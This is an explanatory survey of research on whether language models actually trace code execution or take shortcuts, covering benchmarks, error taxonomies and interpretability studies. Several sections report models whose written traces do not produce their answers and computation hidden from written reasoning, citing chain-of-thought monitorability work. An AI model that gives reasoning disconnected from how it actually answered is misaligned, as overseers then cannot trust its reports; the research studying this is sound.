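If "01" appears m times, the answer is m(m + 1). The formula holds because each 0 adds twice the number of pairs already read, and each 1 adds 2. For 501 repeats, it gives 501 × 502 = 251502, the correct output. A model that traces eight passes and finds the pattern can get this answer without tracing the other 994.

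The question about the middle of the loop makes this harder. It stops the program after 501 characters (250 full pairs and one extra 0), when the total is 63250 and `b` is 500. A model that applies m(m + 1) to the 250 full pairs gets 62750, and one that reads a character too many gets 63252. A tester could infer a good deal about what the model did from either wrong answer.

A correct answer would be less informative to the tester, because the intermediate values follow a pattern too. After m pairs and an extra 0, the total is m(m + 3) and `b` is 2m. After any complete pair, `b` is 2, which answers the question about the end of the loop. A model could therefore answer all four questions without tracing the long run.

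Irregular inputs would be a better test. Changing the 502nd character from 1 to 0 keeps the number of passes the same but changes the output to 252001. A model that answers 251502 has missed the break in the pattern. A model could still treat the string as two regular stretches with a flaw between them. A random string of 1,002 digits would have much less regularity to exploit.

A model can know a shortcut and still give the wrong answer. In a small pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol received a true statement about how each of 12 difficult programs behaves, such as a recurrence that its values obey. Over three sessions per program, correct answers rose from 24 to 26 of 36 when the model returned only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also gave a rationale. In some rationales, the model stated the relation correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic or in copying values.

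### Compounding errors

A model that traces every step must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all N steps right with probability p^N. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is about 37 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance falls below one half after 69 steps.

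Small gains in accuracy per step therefore have a large effect on long runs. Raising accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37 to 90 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with a chance of success s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50 percent chance, the same improvement raises that number from about 690 to about 6,900.

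The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Real models can break all three assumptions.

Errors may share a cause. Suppose a model gets every step wrong in one program out of a thousand because it misunderstands an operation, and makes no other mistakes. If all the programs have 1,000 steps, its average accuracy per step is again 99.9 percent, but it completes 99.9 percent of the programs correctly instead of 37 percent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that the formula is exact only when errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but finds that long tasks tend to go either well or badly wrong.

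Models can also become less accurate as they go. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, reached turn 15 without an error less than half the time.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Models made more errors at turn 100 when more of these earlier answers were wrong. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

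The researchers also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These 2025 results show that some models could already carry out long runs of simple steps. Sums are easier than most loops, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while each pass of most loops depends on the one before.

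Some steps are also harder than others. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested Meta's Code World Model on nested functions, where each function works on the result of the one inside it. With non-string data, such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 programs right at a depth of five. With strings, it was right 95.3 percent of the time on single functions but only 25 percent of the time at a depth of five, where independent errors would predict about 79 percent.

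Rahmani attributes the problem to tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the tokenizer groups the characters in "a-.-.b" differently, so that token does not appear there. A model asked to split the string at the separator may fail to find it. Each string operation can regroup the characters again, so the difficulty grows with depth.

Rahmani also found that the Code World Model failed on long runs mostly because it miscopied the next command. The programs repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, and the model had to write each command and then the resulting values. A miscopied command made every later state wrong, and accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still right 90 percent of the time after 128 shuffles. If errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 1,200 steps.

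The checkpoint benchmark allows a rough check of the formula. If every step is equally reliable, doubling the number of steps at least doubles the odds of a wrong answer. In the benchmark's Python programs, doubling the run length raised those odds by only about 5 percent, with an interval from a 1 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. That estimate adjusts for the type of question, the model setting and the amount of data in memory.

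Models that often skip steps would produce a weak relationship like this, but other factors can also weaken it. The adjustment for question type removes much of the contrast between short and long runs. Steps are also harder in some programs than in others. Finally, the benchmark counts the interpreter's small operations, which may not match the steps a model takes.

### Whole repositories and other languages

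Real software is harder to trace than contest programs because a single run can pass through many files. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) compares six models on CRUXEval and on code from real projects, and reports a 52.22 percent drop in output prediction from CRUXEval to the project code.

In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked models 480 questions about test runs in 12 large Python repositories. The median question concerned a run that executed nearly 4,000 lines. Models could browse the files but not run any code, and their answers had to match the recorded ones exactly. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 37.7 percent correctly.

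The model's accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. It scored 81 percent on questions about whether a property held across a set of tests, 70 percent on which lines ran within one function, and 48 percent on the values of variables during a single test. It almost always failed when it had to list which assignment supplied each value that the program later used, getting 4 of 59 questions right for single tests and none of 33 for groups of tests. In one case it listed 260 links between assignments and uses for a run that contained 44.

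Exact matching does not explain most of the failures, though it is a harsh standard for long lists. The researchers read GPT-5.4's 299 wrong answers and classed only 7 percent as formatting errors or near misses. Sometimes the model found the right path through the code but still gave a wrong value, such as one from an earlier pass through a loop.

The researchers also changed the inputs to 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, and its score fell from 100 to 43.1 percent. The method would produce a large fall even if the model had not recalled any answers, because the researchers picked questions it got right, told another model to favour unusual cases, and kept revising the inputs that GPT-5.4 still handled. The scores of two models that played no part in the selection also fell, from 47 or 48 percent to 24 percent, so the new inputs were probably harder in general.

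The 43.1 percent also seems to count as still correct six questions for which the researchers found no valid new input. On the other 52, GPT-5.4 was right 19 times, or 36.5 percent.

*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) introduces TraceEval, a test built from programs in 14 languages. As they run, the programs print a record of their progress that can be up to 300 lines long, and the model has to predict all of it. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.6 percent of the 1,050 records exactly right.

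Compounding errors alone could produce a score that low. A model that independently got each line right 97 percent of the time would get all of a 100-line record right only about 5 percent of the time. But Claude also scored just 30.8 percent on a measure that gives partial credit for matching pairs of neighbouring lines, so it was making far more than occasional errors. The test is also deliberately hard. The researchers removed programs on which smaller models failed almost completely, then kept the 75 in each language on which those models did worst.

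### Training on execution traces

Ordinary code shows a model what programs look like but seldom what happens when they run. To teach the Code World Model this, Meta's researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. The model learned to predict the next line to execute and the values that result. *CWM* compares four ways of getting it to answer CRUXEval's output questions:

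| How the model answers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Jumps straight to the return value, in the trace format | 58.1 |
| States the output directly, in ordinary text | 66.6 |
| Writes the full trace, line by line | 87.7 |
| Reasons freely, then answers | 94.3 |

In a separate check, about 97 percent of the states in its traces matched the real ones exactly. Free reasoning was still more accurate than a full trace, though it used an average of 1,164 tokens compared with 497. A model that reasons freely can double-check a step or skip a tedious loop, so the most accurate method also gives the least evidence of whether the model followed the program.

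Beck and colleagues trained the Code World Model further to act as what they call a neural debugger. Programmers use a debugger to pause a program at a chosen line or to step over a function without viewing its steps. The neural debugger takes the same commands and predicts the program's state at the next stop. When it jumped straight to a function's return, it predicted 77.9 percent of CRUXEval's outputs correctly, compared with 58.1 percent for the original model. Naming the line to stop at raised the neural debugger's accuracy to 83.2 percent. It predicted the next line reliably, and most of its mistakes were in the values of variables.

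In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite recorded execution traces as plain-English explanations, then trained smaller models on those explanations. CRUXEval accuracy rose from 37.5 to 68.0 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 75.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on contest programs, rewarding the model for each correct output. Training on traces mattered less after this stage. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 percent on one set of contest programs with trace training and 75.7 percent without it.

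### Simulation or a larger store of answers

Training on millions of traces also exposes a model to millions of outputs, so higher scores could come from recall. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* found that models retained the behaviour of functions they had trained on, and a model could plausibly retain outputs from traces in much the same way.

Several results are hard to explain by recall alone. The Code World Model was 21 points more accurate with a full trace than with a direct answer, and a model that had memorised an output would not need the steps in between. The neural debugger was more accurate when the prompt showed more of the run, which should not help a model that had memorised the output. Most convincingly, the model Rahmani tested usually got the results of 128 arbitrary shuffles right when he supplied the commands, and it could not have memorised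 those results.

A cleaner approach is to train only on randomly generated programs. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a model trained this way on traces of at most 128 lines and tested on separate programs with traces of up to 7,552 lines. The model cannot succeed on the longest of these by recalling a whole trace, because it never trained on one that long.

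Models that trace execution well are not necessarily better at answering other questions about how programs behave. Meta's researchers asked models whether each of 230 Python programs would eventually stop. A finite trace cannot show that a program runs forever. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3 32B, a general model of the same size, both scored about 94 percent. Without reasoning, the Code World Model scored 37 percent and Qwen3 scored 49 percent.

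Training can also reward the recognition shortcut. For reinforcement learning, Maimon and colleagues kept only correct solutions to contest problems, and all correct solutions to a problem print the same thing. A model that recognised the problem and worked out the expected answer would get the same reward as one that traced the code. Their tests included incorrect solutions, and accuracy on those alone would be more informative, particularly where a bug changes the output.

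## Checking the written steps against the real execution

When a model writes out its steps, a tester can check them as well as the answer, because an interpreter can supply the true value of every variable at every step. Here is a program to try this on:

```python
def f(items):
    level = peak = 0
    for x in items:
        level = max(level + x, 0)
        peak = max(peak, level)
    return peak

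print(f([3, 2, -7, 4, 6]))
```

The program prints 10. On each pass, `level` changes by the next number in the list but never drops below zero, and `peak` holds the highest level so far. This is Kadane's algorithm, a well-known way to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, which here is 4 + 6.

### Finding the first divergence

The tester first instruments the program by adding code that records its state as it runs. Here, `print(level, peak)` at the end of the loop body is enough. For longer programs, a tracer can record the state automatically. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote one for Python in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*. It stores the line number and local variables for each executed line. Recording every line can produce a trace too long to manage, so *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a method for training models to trace code, uses a language model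 to insert print statements only at selected points. The model being trained then has to predict each printed value.

The tester asks the model for the same variables at the same points and compares the two records. It is best to match entries by line and pass rather than by position in the text, because otherwise one missing pass would make every later entry look wrong. Python's built-in tracing hook reports a line just before it runs, so a comparison that ignores this can be off by one step throughout.

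The first entry that doesn't match is the first divergence. These two invented traces both end with the right answer (each cell gives `level`, then `peak`):

| Pass | x | Real values | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| 3 | −7 | 0, 5 | 0, 6 | −2, 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 | 2, 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |
| Answer | | 10 | 10 | 10 |

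Trace A diverges on pass 2, where the model adds 3 and 2 and gets 6. The mistake doesn't affect the final result, because subtracting 7 takes `level` to zero either way and the last value, 10, replaces the wrong `peak`.

Trace B diverges from the real execution on pass 3, where the model lets `level` go negative. The values it wrote then lead to 8, but it answers 10, so the answer didn't come from the written steps. The model may have recognised the algorithm and picked out 4 and 6 as the largest sum.

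A tester can tell such cases apart mechanically by restarting the real program from the model's wrong values. The program still returns 10 when restarted from trace A's values after pass 2, so the error cancelled out. It returns 8 when restarted from trace B's values after pass 3, so the correct answer needs another explanation.

When the final answer is wrong, the first step that diverges from the real execution may not be the cause. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which labels errors in models' worked solutions, marks the earliest false step even if the model later repairs it. In one example, the label goes on step 2, where the solution gives the wrong starting height for a falling body, although a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer.

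### Coherent traces and suspicious answers

Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand (2025) built a test called CES around a similar distinction. They presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, in *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*. CES checks the values a model predicts during a run and whether the simulation is coherent, meaning that it obeys the ordinary logic of execution even if some of its values are wrong.

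Trace A is coherent in this sense because everything after the bad sum follows from it. Trace B is incoherent because its answer contradicts the values before it. A trace would also be incoherent if the model decided that an `if` condition was false and then carried out the lines under it anyway.

A correct output from an incoherent simulation is suspicious. Liu and colleagues attribute such outputs to reasoning shortcuts, hallucinations or leaked test data, and CES lets a tester discount them. They tested 16 models, three of them reasoning models, on HumanEval, a public set of 164 short Python problems from 2021. Of the simulations, 81.42 percent were coherent, and 46.92 percent of the coherent ones ended in a correct output. Combining the two figures gives this breakdown:

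- 38.2 percent of simulations were coherent and gave the correct output
- 43.2 percent were coherent and gave a wrong output
- 18.6 percent were incoherent

Suspiciously correct outputs therefore make up at most 18.6 percent of the total. Coherent simulations with wrong outputs were more than twice as common. In those, the models evidently followed the program's logic but got values wrong, as expected of a model that simulates imperfectly.

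The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, had the most incoherent simulations. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to natural-language shortcuts, such as hints about a program's purpose in its names and comments. Stronger models are probably better at guessing an output from such hints, so they have less need to trace. Their incoherent simulations therefore don't show that they trace worse than weaker models.

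CES also measures how consistent a model is across several tests of one program, grouped by the prime paths they take. A prime path, a concept from software testing, is a route through a program's blocks of code that doesn't repeat a block, except that it may end where it began, and that isn't part of a longer such route. A model that has really worked out how a program behaves on one path should also handle other inputs that take the same path. Liu and colleagues grade consistency as strong, weak or random, and found that 48.87 percent of it was random, 45.37 percent weak and less than 6 percent strong.

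These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. In the example program, every list of two or more numbers covers the same prime paths, whether it has 5 numbers or 500. A model that traces carefully but sometimes makes mistakes could easily get the short list right and the long one wrong. A test of whether a model understands a path should use inputs that also need similar numbers of steps and similar arithmetic.

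### Nine kinds of tracing error

Abdollahi and colleagues, whose examples of numerical mistakes came up earlier, give the most detailed account of what goes wrong in failed traces. They used 427 Python programs, with 164 from HumanEval+ (an extended version of HumanEval) and 263 from medium or hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge cases and two invalid inputs, such as a call with a missing argument. Four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) each received the resulting 5,124 questions. Accuracy ranged from about 85 to 98 percent, depending on the model, the program set and the type of input.

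Three researchers independently read the trace behind each wrong answer. They marked the statement where it first departed from the real run and described what went wrong in the trace as a whole. Adding up their counts for the regular and edge inputs gives these totals:

| Kind of error | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 670 |
| Indexing | Reading a range that contains no numbers as −11 to −1 | 127 |
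| Misreporting the final output | Reaching "aaayyyaba" and answering "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
| Skipping statements | Leaving out updates inside a loop | 113 |
| Failing to verify a fact or follow the logic | Treating 2639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 | 99 |
| Misreading the input | Getting the length of an input wrong | 97 |
| Control flow | Judging a false condition to be true | 89 |
| Misjudging a built-in function | Giving the wrong result for an MD5 hash | 55 |
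| Hallucination | Making up large numbers instead of calculating them | 34 |

The paper's summary ranks control-flow errors second, but its counts put them seventh. Where the errors occurred also suggests trouble with arithmetic and copying more than with branching. Just over half of the traces first went wrong at a basic statement, such as an assignment. The programs that models failed on also had simpler branching, on average, than those they got right.

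Most of these failures therefore look like slips by a model that was otherwise following the code. Skipped statements and hallucinations look more like shortcuts, but together they make up only about a tenth of the total. But the researchers read only traces with wrong answers, so their counts exclude any suspicious cases where a model skipped the steps and still answered correctly.

They also tested whether fixing a wrong calculation would fix the answer. For a sample of computation errors, they wrote each wrong calculation by hand as a short Python expression and ran it. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the true result, and asked it to continue. The number of wrong answers fell from 439 to 181, a drop of about 58 percent.

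In many cases, then, the faulty calculation was probably all that kept the model from the right answer. But some models might have succeeded just by trying again, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the correction's. In the remaining failures, models sometimes didn't use the supplied result, made new mistakes or had other errors in their logic. The method also isn't automatic yet, because a person had to find each error first.

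### Several questions about one run

A tester can also check a model that doesn't write out a trace, by asking several questions about the same run. Chen and colleagues did this with REval, the benchmark for which they wrote their tracer. It has four types of question:

- Does a certain line run?
- What value and type does a certain variable have after that line?
- Which line runs next?
- What is the output?

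GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the 15 models tested, got 88.4 percent of the first type right, 71.4 percent of the second, 57.7 percent of the third and 82.6 percent of the fourth. It was much better at giving the output than at naming the next line, although a step-by-step trace has to work out the next line many times before it reaches the output. These results are from 2024, but *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found a similar gap in newer models, which did worse on values in the middle of a run than on final outputs.

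One of the REval questions uses a function that finds the largest prime factor of 15. The function tries each number from 2 to 15 and stores each new largest prime factor it finds. The model must identify the line that runs immediately after the one that stores a factor. The correct answer is the top of the loop, because the function finds 3 and 5 before it has tried every number. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model chose the final `return` line instead. A model could easily make that mistake and still correctly give 5 as the largest prime factor of 15.

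Chen and colleagues combine the four results into an Incremental Consistency score. They assume that each question requires the knowledge that the previous one tests. A model gets 1 point if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the first three are, 1/4 if only the first two are, and 1/8 if only the first is. Any other pattern scores zero, including a right output after a wrong answer about the next line. The final score is the average number of points multiplied by 100. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5, and the average across all the models was 10.3.

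The score has two weaknesses as a test for shortcuts. A model that gets all four questions wrong is consistent but still scores zero, so the score partly measures ability. Across models, it correlated at 0.94 with average accuracy. Some patterns that score zero also aren't evidence of a shortcut. The line that runs after a simple assignment is usually the one below it, whatever the value, so a model can get the value wrong and the next line right without contradicting itself.

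*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) presents DexBench, a benchmark published in April with 445 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the model lists every line that runs on a given input. The second works in the opposite direction: the model changes the input so that the program enters a branch the original input didn't reach. Any input that reaches the branch is accepted, so there is no single published answer to recall.

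One of the programs counts how often a letter occurs in "abbkebaniuuwrzvr". If the count is even, it enters a loop that removes the letter, and if the count is odd, it empties the whole list. In the original input, the letter is "m", which doesn't occur, so the loop has nothing to remove. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that it needed a letter with an even count above zero. It then chose "b", counting four occurrences when there are only three, so the program emptied the list instead. The written reasoning shows that Claude understood the condition but miscounted.

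The second task can be easier than the first because a model may only have to understand one condition. On the HumanEval programs, Llama 3.2 3B never listed the executed lines correctly, but it found a suitable input 21 percent of the time. Hasanov and colleagues therefore count a success only when a model gets both tasks right. These are some of the results with one attempt per task, as percentages:

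| Model and programs | Executed lines | Changed input | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, CRUXEval | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 83.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini, HumanEval | 79.0 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, CRUXEval | 34.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The last column is the product of the two separate scores, which is the joint score to expect if success on one task were unrelated to success on the other. The real joint scores are very close to it, so there is little sign that models tend to succeed at both tasks on the same programs. That tendency should appear if both answers came from the same causal understanding of how a program executes, which is what Hasanov and colleagues argue the joint score reflects.

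Formatting may be part of the reason. In 79 of the 88 errors that the researchers recorded for Grok-4 on the first task, the model listed lines that don't count as executable. A model can make that mistake even after tracing the program perfectly. Questions about values avoid the problem if the tester specifies exactly when to read each variable.

### Right answers after wrong steps

A wrong trace with a right answer is evidence that the model reached the answer some other way only if the error should have changed the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues measured how often such errors should have done so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained small models from scratch on artificial maths word problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems took up to 15 operations, and all their traces were valid.

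On new problems with 15 operations, only 0.5 percent of the model's correct answers had an invalid trace. With 23 operations, more than the model had ever seen in training, the share was 31.6 percent, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers. In about half of these 750 cases, the trace itself was malformed, for instance because it used a symbol that the model had never defined. In nearly all the rest, 377 cases, a step used the wrong quantity. The correct answer survived for these reasons:

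- In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result.
- In 119, a later step in the trace multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, a wrong value affected the later steps, but the answer still matched.
- In 4, nothing used the wrong value again.

Most of these errors were harmless by luck, so they are weak evidence about whether the model had another way to reach the answer. Such luck was unusually common here because the problems use only the numbers 0 to 22 and about 15 percent of the answers are 0. Programs can also hide errors by taking a maximum, returning yes or no, or overwriting a variable. A running total of irregular numbers is much less likely to hide errors, so it is a better test.

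The 234 cases also show a limit of comparing values. If two variables hold 0 and the model reads the wrong one, its trace will still match the real run. Inputs that give each variable a different value make this mistake visible.

Copying errors are another innocent explanation. A model may work out that `level` is 5, write 6 by mistake and then continue from 5. Restarting the program from the written 6 could wrongly suggest that the model took a shortcut. But a copying error usually affects only one entry before the trace returns to the correct values, whereas trace B stays wrong until the answer. Repeating the question also helps identify copying errors, since a random slip is unlikely to recur in the same place.

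Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues shows that a model can reach correct answers without relying on the steps it writes. They trained a model on problems paired with the traces of other, unrelated problems. It learned to write irrelevant steps before every answer but still got 82 percent of problems within the training range right. A model trained to answer without any trace got 88 percent, so the irrelevant steps evidently weren't helping. On problems with 15 operations, the two models scored 20 and 25 percent, compared with 99 percent for the model trained on valid traces. A model that writes meaningless steps is therefore most likely to still answer correctly on short problems, where it can manage without useful steps.

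But an invalid trace can still be useful. When the researchers scrambled the first 30 percent of the sentences in each training trace, none of the resulting model's traces passed the checker, yet the model still got 75 percent of the 15-operation problems right. It was apparently using the steps even though they were invalid.

### Correct steps that did not produce the answer

A model can also write a correct trace and get the answer some other way. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Breaking the Chain* by editing traces. Twelve models, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off, wrote an execution trace and an output for 788 CRUXEval functions. The researchers then either changed a value in a correct trace or corrected a wrong one, and asked the model for the output again. If the answer depends on the trace, it should change to match the edited version.

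The largest model, Qwen3 235B, gave an output that matched its own trace 74 percent of the time but matched the edited trace only 17 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's output matched its own trace less often, at 60 percent, but matched the edited trace far more often, at 47 percent. Somov and colleagues conclude that the more capable Qwen models tend to ignore the trace and compute the output directly from the code.

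A model that doesn't follow an edited trace may have noticed the false value and given the program's real output, which is arguably its job. The researchers told models that someone might have altered the trace and that the trace should take priority, but this made no difference for Qwen3 8B. Models followed the edits much more often when they had to pass the trace to a tool that worked out the output, so they could read the edits. The experiment shows that a capable model can answer without relying on its trace, but an unedited trace may still have helped it reach its original answer.

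*StepCodeReasoner* makes the model predict each printed value in order before it answers, and the paper says this format ensures that the answer follows from the simulation. The editing results suggest that text order alone can't guarantee this. Evidence from networks' internals also shows that a model's explanation can differ from the process that produced its answer.

A model that recalls a program's output could write steps to fit it. If the program is famous and the input is the textbook one, the model might recall the steps too, because teaching materials often include them. Irregular intermediate values make this much harder, because the final output doesn't help with filling in hundreds of unpredictable states. A model that gets all of those states right must have computed them, so the trace is good evidence that it can simulate the program, even if it recalled the final answer.

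Changing the question can help expose steps that a model wrote to fit an answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) did this with school maths problems, checking whether the procedure in a model's trace also gave the right answer to an altered version of the problem. Traces that had reached the right answer passed 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for traces that had reached a wrong one. That check required the right answers to the altered problems. The paper's separate test for practical use doesn't need those answers but was less reliable, rejecting 83.6 percent of wrong traces but also 45.5 percent of correct ones. For a program, an interpreter can supply the right answers, so a tester can change the input and compare every state again, since steps that fit one known output are unlikely to fit the next.

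## Computation that leaves no written steps

Language models often give a program's output without writing any steps. They may still have done some or all of the program's work, because a network does a great deal of calculation to produce even one token. A reply of only "832040" therefore doesn't show that the model recalled the number.

### What fits between two tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list up through the layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second mechanism transforms the result. After the top layer, the model chooses the next token. When the model reads a line such as `b = a + 5`, one layer might fetch the value of `a` and a later one might add 5, without either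 step appearing in the text.

The number of layers in a model limits how many dependent steps it can compute without writing anything, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because all its tokens pass through the same layers in parallel. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the model can continue the chain of steps through all the layers again.

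A network with 60 layers that used two of them for each addition could do at most 30 additions, each depending on the one before, before writing anything. That would cover the 30 passes of the Fibonacci program but leave no layers for reading the code.

The limit applies to dependent steps, though, and a loop may have fewer of those than it has passes. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 dependent additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on takes 10 rounds. Fibonacci numbers have a similar shortcut. If F(k) is the kth Fibonacci number, then F(2k) = F(k) × (2F(k + 1) − F(k)), and a related formula gives F(2k + 1). Applying these formulas four times takes k from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and then 30.

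Such a rearrangement, like a closed formula, is real computation even though it doesn't simulate the program. So when a model gives the right answer to a very long loop without writing any steps, that doesn't prove it recalled the answer.

Some newer designs, such as looped models, also loosen the limit. A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more dependent steps than its number of layers suggests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies Ouro as the only open family of strong reasoning models that let researchers vary the number of loops. A proposed test for code is to turn off written reasoning and ask the model, at several loop counts, what programs with long chains of dependent steps output. If accuracy rose with the loop count on those programs but not on famous ones,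 that would point to hidden computation.

### A stored table or a learned rule

A small experiment shows that a network trained to predict tokens can learn to calculate rather than just store answers. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained transformers with about 701,000 parameters to add or multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary. They used 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs for training and kept the other 4,096 for testing.

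For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the addition questions with each answer replaced by a random eight-digit binary string. No rule connected the questions to these answers, so the network could only memorise them.

| Task | Passes through the training data | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Fewer than 50 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
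| Multiplication | About 250 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Random answers | 1,000 | 87.8% | Never improved |

The new pairs are the best evidence of calculation, because a memorised table has no entries for them. Copying the answer to a similar question wouldn't work either. In binary, 126 and 127 differ in one digit, but adding 1 to each gives 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in all eight. The slow progress on random answers also suggests that memorising was harder for this network than calculating.

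Memorizing a famous output may not be harder than computing it. The network in the control experiment had to store 12,288 unrelated answers, whereas a large language model has to store only one number, 832040, which may appear on thousands of pages in its training data. The experiment shows that an answer given without written steps need not come from memory, but it gives no reason to doubt that models recall famous outputs.

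Maltoni and Ferrara propose that the network converts the digits into an internal representation of each number's size, calculates with those sizes, and converts the result back into digits. If so, the network learned a different method from the usual written one, which works digit by digit and carries as it goes.

### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Memorisation is even less plausible when the network has to continue a sequence it has never seen. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on the output of pseudo-random number generators. The networks received only the numbers and had to predict the next one, whereas the models in the earlier generator experiment received the generator's code and worked out its output.

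The generators keep a hidden state, s. At each step they replace s with the remainder when a × s + c is divided by m, where a, c and m are fixed. Most of them then scramble the state's binary digits by shifting, combining and rotating them, and output only part of the result. NumPy's default generator works this way, with a far larger state than the networks had to handle.

In the main experiments, m was 65,536. The networks were trained on sequences from about a million combinations of a and c, roughly 0.2 percent of the suitable ones, and tested on sequences whose values of a and c were not in the training data. A network trained on one type of generator predicted new sequences almost perfectly after 128 numbers, while a network trained on several types at once passed 90 percent accuracy after 512. For a simpler type that output only one binary digit at a time, accuracy reached 95 percent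 by the 256th digit, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Tao and Barkeshli also varied the amount of training data. With more training sequences, the network became worse at predicting early numbers in those sequences but better at predicting later numbers in new ones. They interpret this as a shift from memorising to more general strategies. Comparing results on training programs and new programs could help in the same way, since a model that stores outputs should do best on the programs it trained on.

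The researchers then examined the networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a transformer learns for each token it can read. Here, every possible output was a token. The embeddings clustered by the arrangement of zeros in each number's binary form, regardless of rotation. For example, 15, 30 and 60 fall in the same cluster because their binary forms are 00001111, 00011110 and 00111100. This makes sense for a generator whose last step is to rotate the binary digits.

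In a four-layer network trained on several types of generator, the third layer's activations also came to differ by type, although the network was never given the type. By the 64th number, the activations separated the simplest type from the others, and by the 128th they separated all of them. Disabling individual attention components showed that several mattered more for some types than for others.

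These findings show what the network keeps track of, but not how it gets the next number. Tao and Barkeshli leave the full mechanism to future work. One clue suggests that it may not follow the generator's own steps. Accuracy rises in jumps when the position in the sequence reaches a power of two, and the low binary digits of the hidden state repeat at just such intervals. A tiny generator shows why that helps. Multiplying by 5, adding 3 and keeping the remainder after division by 16, starting from 0, gives

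0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then 0 again. After division by 4, the remainders are 0, 3, 2, 1, over and over. Anyone who notices the cycle can predict the last two binary digits of every number without multiplying anything. Earlier research on simpler generators found transformers exploiting these cycles. If the same is true here, the networks compute their answers but do not simulate the generator.

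### How a language model adds

The networks in those experiments were small and learned one kind of task. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 6". They then traced how some features activate others. A group of features connected in this way is called a circuit.

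Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other finds the exact last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the paths give 95.

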